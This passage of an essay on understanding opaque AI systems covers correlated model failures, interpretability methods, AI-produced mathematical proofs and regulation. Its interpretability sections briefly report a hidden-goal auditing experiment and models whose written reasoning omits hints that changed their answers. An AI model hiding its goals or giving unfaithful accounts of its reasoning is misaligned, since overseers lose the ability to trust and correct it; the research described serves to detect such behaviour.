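The rate at which pairs of models fail together can also mislead about how often a whole group will. Suppose there are three models and four equally common types of question. In one case, all three models fail on the first type, and a different model fails alone on each of the others. In another, no model fails on the first type, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both cases, each model fails half the time and any two fail together a quarter of the time. But all three fail together on a quarter of questions in the first case and never in the second.

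Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 suppliers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together was only 2.1%. With so few problems, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%, and one or two wrong answer keys would affect the result. Still, no company could have solved those 17 problems by choosing among the models' answers or taking a vote.

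Forecasts seem to have even more in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the errors are equally large, averaging three such forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. But part of this correlation is unavoidable. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 percentage points.

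The same difficulty affects tests of knowledge. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the hard ones right, that figure rises to 76%, even if neither model influences the other and they share no particular flaw.

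Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards, allowing for each question's difficulty. Most of the extra agreement shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, a question that falls in it will look hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, although they probably have much in common. Their similarity appeared once the researchers added models from other companies.

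Two models may miss the same tumour because the scan is hard to read or because they share a flaw. The reason makes little difference to a hospital choosing a backup, but it matters more when the hospital decides what to do next. The hospital needs a better scan if the scan is hard for any reader, whereas a radiologist may see the tumour at once if the scan is hard only for AI models.

A hospital can test whether two readers of scans miss the same tumours without understanding how either one works. Suppose its software misses 200 tumours in a large test. A second program also misses 200, including 150 that the first missed. A radiologist misses 500, but only 40 of the 200 that the software missed. She is less accurate than the second program but a better check on the software, because fewer tumours would get past them both. The hospital would have to repeat the test after buying a new scanner,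 unless somebody could explain why the software misses the tumours it does.

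## Whether explanation can catch up

A hospital trying to find out why its software misses certain tumours would need someone who can look inside the trained model and explain what it does. Nobody knows whether people explain technologies as fast as they adopt unexplained ones, but there is some evidence about how quickly they can explain AI models and the discoveries made with them.

### Looking inside a model

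A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation. Most of these numbers respond to many unrelated things, probably because a model has more concepts to store than numbers to store them in. This makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one thing, such as anger or the French language. The model seems to represent a concept as a *feature*, a pattern across many numbers.

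Researchers look for features by training a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It tries to rebuild each list of activations, *x*, from a large dictionary of patterns:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a pattern, each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the total strength of the patterns. The second penalty pushes most of the *f*s to zero, so each piece of text involves only a few patterns. A person can then read the texts in which a pattern is strong and guess what it stands for.

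In May 2024 Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active whenever a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers raised it far above its usual strength, the model claimed to be the bridge. Their guess about what the feature represented had therefore predicted the effect of changing the model, as an explanation should.

Researchers also trace circuits, the chains through which features influence one another, to learn how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

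### How much these accounts cover

Anthropic's researchers said circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published, such as the one about Dallas, were among these successes. Even in these cases, the method captured only part of the model's calculation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words.

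In June 2024, OpenAI found 16 million features in GPT-4, then measured what they left out by running the model with activations rebuilt from those features in place of the real ones. Performance fell to roughly that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore missed much of what made GPT-4 better than models trained with less computing power.

There is no agreed way to calculate how much of a model people can explain, and neither figure measures it. A quarter of the prompts does not represent a quarter of the model's behaviour, because the researchers chose the prompts, and the unusual prompts that cause accidents may be harder to trace.

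Researchers have explained some small skills of language models almost completely. In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model counts the characters already in the line and represents the count as a position along a curve. Another part of the model compares this position with the width of earlier lines, and the model starts a new line if the next word will not fit. Explaining this simple skill took a team of researchers, but their account is specific enough to predict what mistakes the model will make if someone alters the count.

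Partial explanations can also be useful. In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using the model's features, its training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Detecting problems is a more modest goal than explaining how models work, but it might be enough for a hospital.

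Researchers at Google DeepMind reported less encouraging results in March 2025. They found that features from sparse autoencoders were worse for detecting harmful requests than a much simpler method, which learns one direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders.

Even good explanations can arrive too late to matter. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, about 14 months after publishing research on the model's internal features. Retiring a model leaves one fewer unexplained technology in use, but its successor takes its place. Researchers can reuse their methods on the new model more easily than their findings, and they have to check how much of the old explanation still applies.

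### Whether a short explanation exists

Some doubt that better methods will help much. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that nobody should expect to compress a terabyte-sized model into something a person can grasp. A book of 100,000 words takes up about 600 kilobytes, so a terabyte holds about 1.7 million such books. Even if researchers could describe the model in a thousandth of that space without losing anything important, the description would still fill about 1,700 books.

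David Weinberger's suggestion that some regularities have no simple theory would then apply to the models themselves. A model that has learned a million separate facts and exceptions may have no explanation much shorter than a list of them.

Researchers also risk finding explanations that aren't there. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features they found scored about as well on the usual automatic measures of interpretability as those from trained models. These scores partly reflect patterns in the text, so a high score doesn't prove that anyone has understood the model.

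But trained networks can sometimes be explained briefly. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, like hours on a clock, so that 112 + 3 makes 2. It converts each number into angles and combines them using trigonometry. Nobody had programmed it to do this, and a few lines of mathematics describe nearly all of the process. But the task has a simple rule, and nobody knows of one for most of what a language model does. Nanda, who went on to lead interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, although he still thought partial understanding was worth having.

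Engineers might avoid the problem by building models that are easier to explain. In November 2025 OpenAI reported training small language models in which almost all the weights were zero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in a program, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that performed equally well. However, these models are far more expensive to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability.

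### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model why it gave an answer would be much easier, but its explanation can be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found two paths, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This explanation was plausible but wrong, like those of the shoppers who judged the stockings.

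Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it. In 2025 Anthropic slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had become harder to tell what its model GPT-6 Astra was doing by reading the model's written reasoning.

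### The 722 manuscripts

AI models also produce results that themselves need explaining. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by a model it had not released. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the model tried. OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%.

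About 42% came with a full proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that it holds. Neal McBurnett, who writes about the subject on his own website, downloaded all the Lean proofs and checked that they were consistent, but says in *After the heroes* (2026) that he didn't understand any of them.

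A simpler theorem shows what he was missing. If you add up the odd numbers from 1, you always get a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. A computer can verify this by algebra, because *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)². A square of tiles with *n* on each side shows why it is true. To make the square one tile larger, you add *n* tiles along one edge, *n* along another and one in the corner, and the total, 2*n* + 1, is the next odd number. The picture also suggests a theorem about cubes. Enlarging a cube of blocks in the same way takes 3*n*² + 3*n* + 1 blocks, so 1 + 7 + 19 should be a cube, and it is 27. Somebody who knew only that a computer had verified the first theorem would have no reason to expect the second.

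A mathematical explanation, like John Vane's explanation of aspirin, lets people predict things they have not yet tested, even though it is not about causes.

### What the certificates leave out

Several people criticized the manuscripts. A mathematician writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the day of the release had begun a new era for mathematics, which is compatible with these criticisms because a result can be important and badly explained.

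Some of the manuscripts were also wrong. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried about the many proofs that no computer had checked.

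Even a valid Lean proof can mislead in two ways. It may prove a slightly different statement from the one mathematicians care about, and according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the statements matched. It may also differ from the written proof beside it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code did not correspond to its paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. An expert who spent months studying the paper might therefore understand a different proof from the one the computer checked.

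Mathematicians can use a result before anybody understands it, much as patients can take modafinil without anyone fully knowing how it works. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had made his own work easier by removing some technical complications. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the interview, reports that he also doubted whether anyone understood the proof, and that nobody had finished checking it.

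His position is safer in one respect. A drug may behave differently in an unusual patient, but a correctly proved theorem holds in every case that meets its conditions. Zittrain's worry about unusual situations therefore hardly applies to results that Lean has certified, as long as the formal statement is the right one. It does apply to uncertified results, because if one is wrong, a later proof that relies on it could fail too.

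Mathematicians also had intellectual debt before AI. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, took many people many years and fills tens of thousands of pages. No human had fully understood it, according to Quanta Magazine. In November 2026, the start-up Axiom Math announced that it had translated the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

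Checking is becoming very fast. Anthropic needed 11 days in September to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and said in November that it could do so in 30 hours. Explanation depends on how fast people can learn. If a specialist needed three months to understand each of the 372 results and write a clear account, all of them would take 93 years of work. OpenAI's model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on each, or 47 days in total. The many thousands of people in the profession could do 93 years of work between them if they wanted to, but they couldn't keep up if companies published a similar batch every month.

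### Explaining the Riemann hypothesis

The best evidence on how fast mathematicians can supply a missing explanation comes from the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no accompanying proof written in ordinary mathematical prose.

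People confirmed within a day that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools compared the theorem with the standard statement, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. This addresses most of the worry about relying on one computer to check another's output, since a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in all of them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that Lean's checker follows strict rules and, unlike Claude, does not work by statistics.

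At that point, nobody could explain the claimed proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments, and that even Alpöge could not explain the argument from end to end. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

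Explanations then appeared quickly:

| Date (2026) | What people had |
|---|---|
| 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean code |
| 21 November | Confirmation that the proof is correct |
| 22 November | An incomplete written account of 265 pages by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo |
| 25 November | Two shorter Lean proofs from Anthropic, of 300,000 and 76,000 lines |
| 2 December | A six-page note on the last part of the argument by Olga Holtz of Berkeley |

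Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also reports that Alpöge later said he was joking about a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure many accounts had repeated. He admitted that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material, so its length had exaggerated how complicated the reasoning was. That is a point against the sceptics who expect complex models to have no short explanation, since the first version of something can be more than 200 times longer than it needs to be.

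The explanation was still far from complete in early December. Holtz shows that if a certain weighted sum over primes never grows faster than a certain rate, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because any exception would make the sum exceed that limit. But she doesn't prove that the sum stays below the limit, which is the hardest part of the argument. For that, readers still have to rely on the Lean code, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Two longer accounts run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that AI did much of the work on both, and that nobody had reviewed either in full.

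This was also the most famous open problem in mathematics, so it attracted far more help than an obscure result about graphs will get. The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that his field gives too much credit for being first to prove something and too little for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and simplifying. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) is more hopeful and expects people who care about understanding to have plenty to look forward to. If universities started to reward digestion, the drift away from theory that Zittrain describes could reverse in mathematics, because AI would have left mathematicians so much to explain.

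It also mattered that Alpöge published all of his code. OpenAI, by contrast, gave a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces, to a committee of five physicists. In November they were satisfied that it solved the first half of a famous problem. They published about a million lines of Lean but not the model's 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Specialists know roughly which route the proof takes, because it builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s, but outsiders have less to work from without the written version.

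### Proteins and radio chips

Biologists can test an answer by experiment, though they have no kernel to certify it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a model from Google DeepMind, predicted many of these shapes with about the accuracy of laboratory measurements. By 2022 its makers had published more than 200 million predictions, whereas biologists had measured fewer than 200,000 structures in the previous half-century.

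AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without describing how the chain folds into it, and nobody can fully explain how the model arrives at its prediction. It does give a confidence score for each part of the shape, which helps biologists decide what to check.

Researchers disagree about how much physics such models have learned. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold could distinguish good candidate shapes from bad ones even without its usual information about related proteins, as if it had learned roughly which shapes are stable. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues tested newer models, including AlphaFold 3, that predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein. When they altered the protein so that the molecule should no longer fit or stick, the models often still put the molecule in the same place, which suggests they had not learned what attracts it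 to the protein. This matters most to a drug company studying new proteins unlike those in the training data, which may also be the ones it most wants to know about.

Engineers have begun to accept designs they can't explain. At the end of 2024, Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton and his colleagues described an AI system that designs parts of chips for wireless signals. Engineers usually combine familiar shapes, such as loops and lines of metal, but the system can put metal anywhere on a grid, and its designs look almost random. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand these designs, but that the designs can work better. He warned that the system still produces faulty designs, which people have to catch.

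The physics of these chips is well known, and engineers can simulate any design before building it. They can't explain why this arrangement works, so they can't tell in advance which piece of metal they could safely move, but with a good simulator they can try each change. Adrian Thompson, a British researcher, had no such simulator in 1996, when he used artificial evolution to make a circuit that told two tones apart. Some parts seemed unconnected to the rest, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. It was reliable only within a temperature range of about ten degrees, because it had evolved to use quirks of one particular chip.

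### Using AI to repay the debt

AI can also help people find missing explanations. In 2025 researchers at McMaster University and MIT reported a new antibiotic, enterololin, that kills certain gut bacteria. An AI model they used predicted that the drug attaches to a group of proteins that bacteria use to build their outer layer. The researchers then grew bacteria that resisted the drug and found mutations in the genes for those proteins. Further experiments also supported the prediction. Explaining how aspirin works took 72 years, while the researchers said their work on enterololin took months instead of the usual year and a half or more.

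The researchers did not have to trust the model, because bacteria that had evolved resistance gave independent evidence. The best use of an opaque system in science is probably to suggest where to look, as it did here, so that researchers can test the suggestion with a method that would expose a mistake.

Companies use AI in a similar way on old software. Morgan Stanley said in 2025 that its own tool had turned nine million lines of old code into plain-English descriptions and saved its programmers 280,000 hours. That is about one hour for every 32 lines, which suggests the bank considers its old code very hard to read. It did not publish how many of the descriptions were correct.

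A bank could measure this by sampling. Suppose the tool describes a program as rounding interest to the nearest penny. An engineer can run the program on a few thousand accounts, and she will soon notice if it actually drops the fraction of a penny. But she can only check what the program does, not why it was written that way. In the spreadsheet that multiplies a column by 1.07, an AI can identify the multiplication at once and may suggest inflation or a pay rise as the reason, but nobody can check that suggestion unless somebody kept the retired colleague's emails.

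AI explanations of AI are even harder to trust. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. OpenAI scored each explanation by how well it predicted when the neuron would be active. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Jing Huang and colleagues then tested some of the explanations GPT-4 had been most confident about and found that even these were often wrong about when the neuron was active. Newer models may write better explanations, but the models to be explained are also larger.

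A second AI could check the first one's explanations, although this works less well if the two share weaknesses. Suppose a tool explains 1,000 behaviours of a payroll system and gets 100 wrong. A checker with different weaknesses might catch 80 of the mistakes, while one with similar weaknesses might catch only 40. The company would then have 60 false explanations on file and, because they had passed the check, would stop looking for the true ones.

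Rubinstein wrote his account of the Riemann proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and Holtz had help from ChatGPT. Mathematicians need not worry much about this, because anyone can compare a written step with Lean code that has passed several checkers. A doctor who asks one model to explain another's diagnosis has no equally reliable way to check the explanation.

### Zittrain's balance sheet

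Zittrain proposes a balance sheet of intellectual debt, which would list what society uses without understanding so that scientists can work first on the entries that matter most. He does not expect every entry to be explained. Nobody needs to find out why peanut butter and banana go well together on a pizza, but an unexplained model that advises doctors deserves attention.

A useful entry would need to include more than the fact that a system is unexplained. A hospital that listed its tumour software would need to record what it uses the software for, which other systems use the results, who would notice a mistake, and how to switch the software off. These details would help even if nobody ever found an explanation. They would also address Neil Lawrence's worry about teams that reuse a model without telling its makers.

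The records would contain errors, as the databases of approved drugs do, and would need regular updating. The total would also mean little, because drugs and trading programs have no common unit.

Persuading people to fill it in may be the hardest part. The British government asks its departments to publish a record of each important algorithm they use, saying what it is for and how it works. This became compulsory for central departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found that only 33 records had been published by January 2025. Private companies would have more to hide and more reason to delay.

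Zittrain also proposes that when a hidden data set or algorithm becomes important enough to the public, its owner should place a copy in escrow with a trusted third party or let universities hold one. He compares this to patents, whose owners must disclose an invention in return for protection, and to the building plans that a city keeps on file.

The comparison with building plans is weak for a trained model, because an engineer can see from a plan which wall holds up the roof but can't understand a model just by reading its weights. Researchers still need the weights to trace circuits, though, and if a supplier went bankrupt, an escrowed copy might be all that investigators had. The Riemann proof is also encouraging for Zittrain, because outsiders began to explain it within days of getting the code. Releasing that code could harm no one, but a store of the most capable models' weights would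 be very attractive to thieves, and the training data may include private or copyrighted material, so escrow would need strict limits on access.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains parts of both proposals. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to keep technical documents on how they trained and tested each model. They must give these to regulators on request, pass some information to firms that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, they must also test for serious risks, try to reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

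Most of this concerns testing and paperwork. The rules for these models come closest to requiring an explanation in their list of technical documents, which covers the reasons for the main design choices, what the model is meant to optimise and, "as applicable", the relevance of its parameters. A company can describe its choices without knowing why the finished model gives a particular answer. The regulator can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. This serves some of the purposes of escrow, but it does not give access to academics who might want to find the theory that explains the model.

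The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that seriously affect them. The organisation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could comply by saying that a model's score counted against an applicant, along with her income and debts, even if nobody knew how the model had produced the score. She could correct an incorrect income figure, but she couldn't challenge the way the model calculated her score.

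Illinois's SB 315 will require audits of frontier AI developers starting in 2028. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and kept honest records, which would have helped at the Royal Bank of Scotland, but they can't certify an explanation that the company doesn't have.

Regulators would find it difficult to demand an explanation. If they approved only models that somebody could explain, they would have to refuse almost every large model now in use, just as a similar rule for medicines would have kept aspirin off the market until 1971. They could more easily require a plain statement of what the maker can't explain and which uses that affects. Cephalon already includes a one-sentence statement of this kind on the label for modafinil. Language models come with nothing comparable, and requiring such a statement would at least force their makers to decide what to put in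 it.
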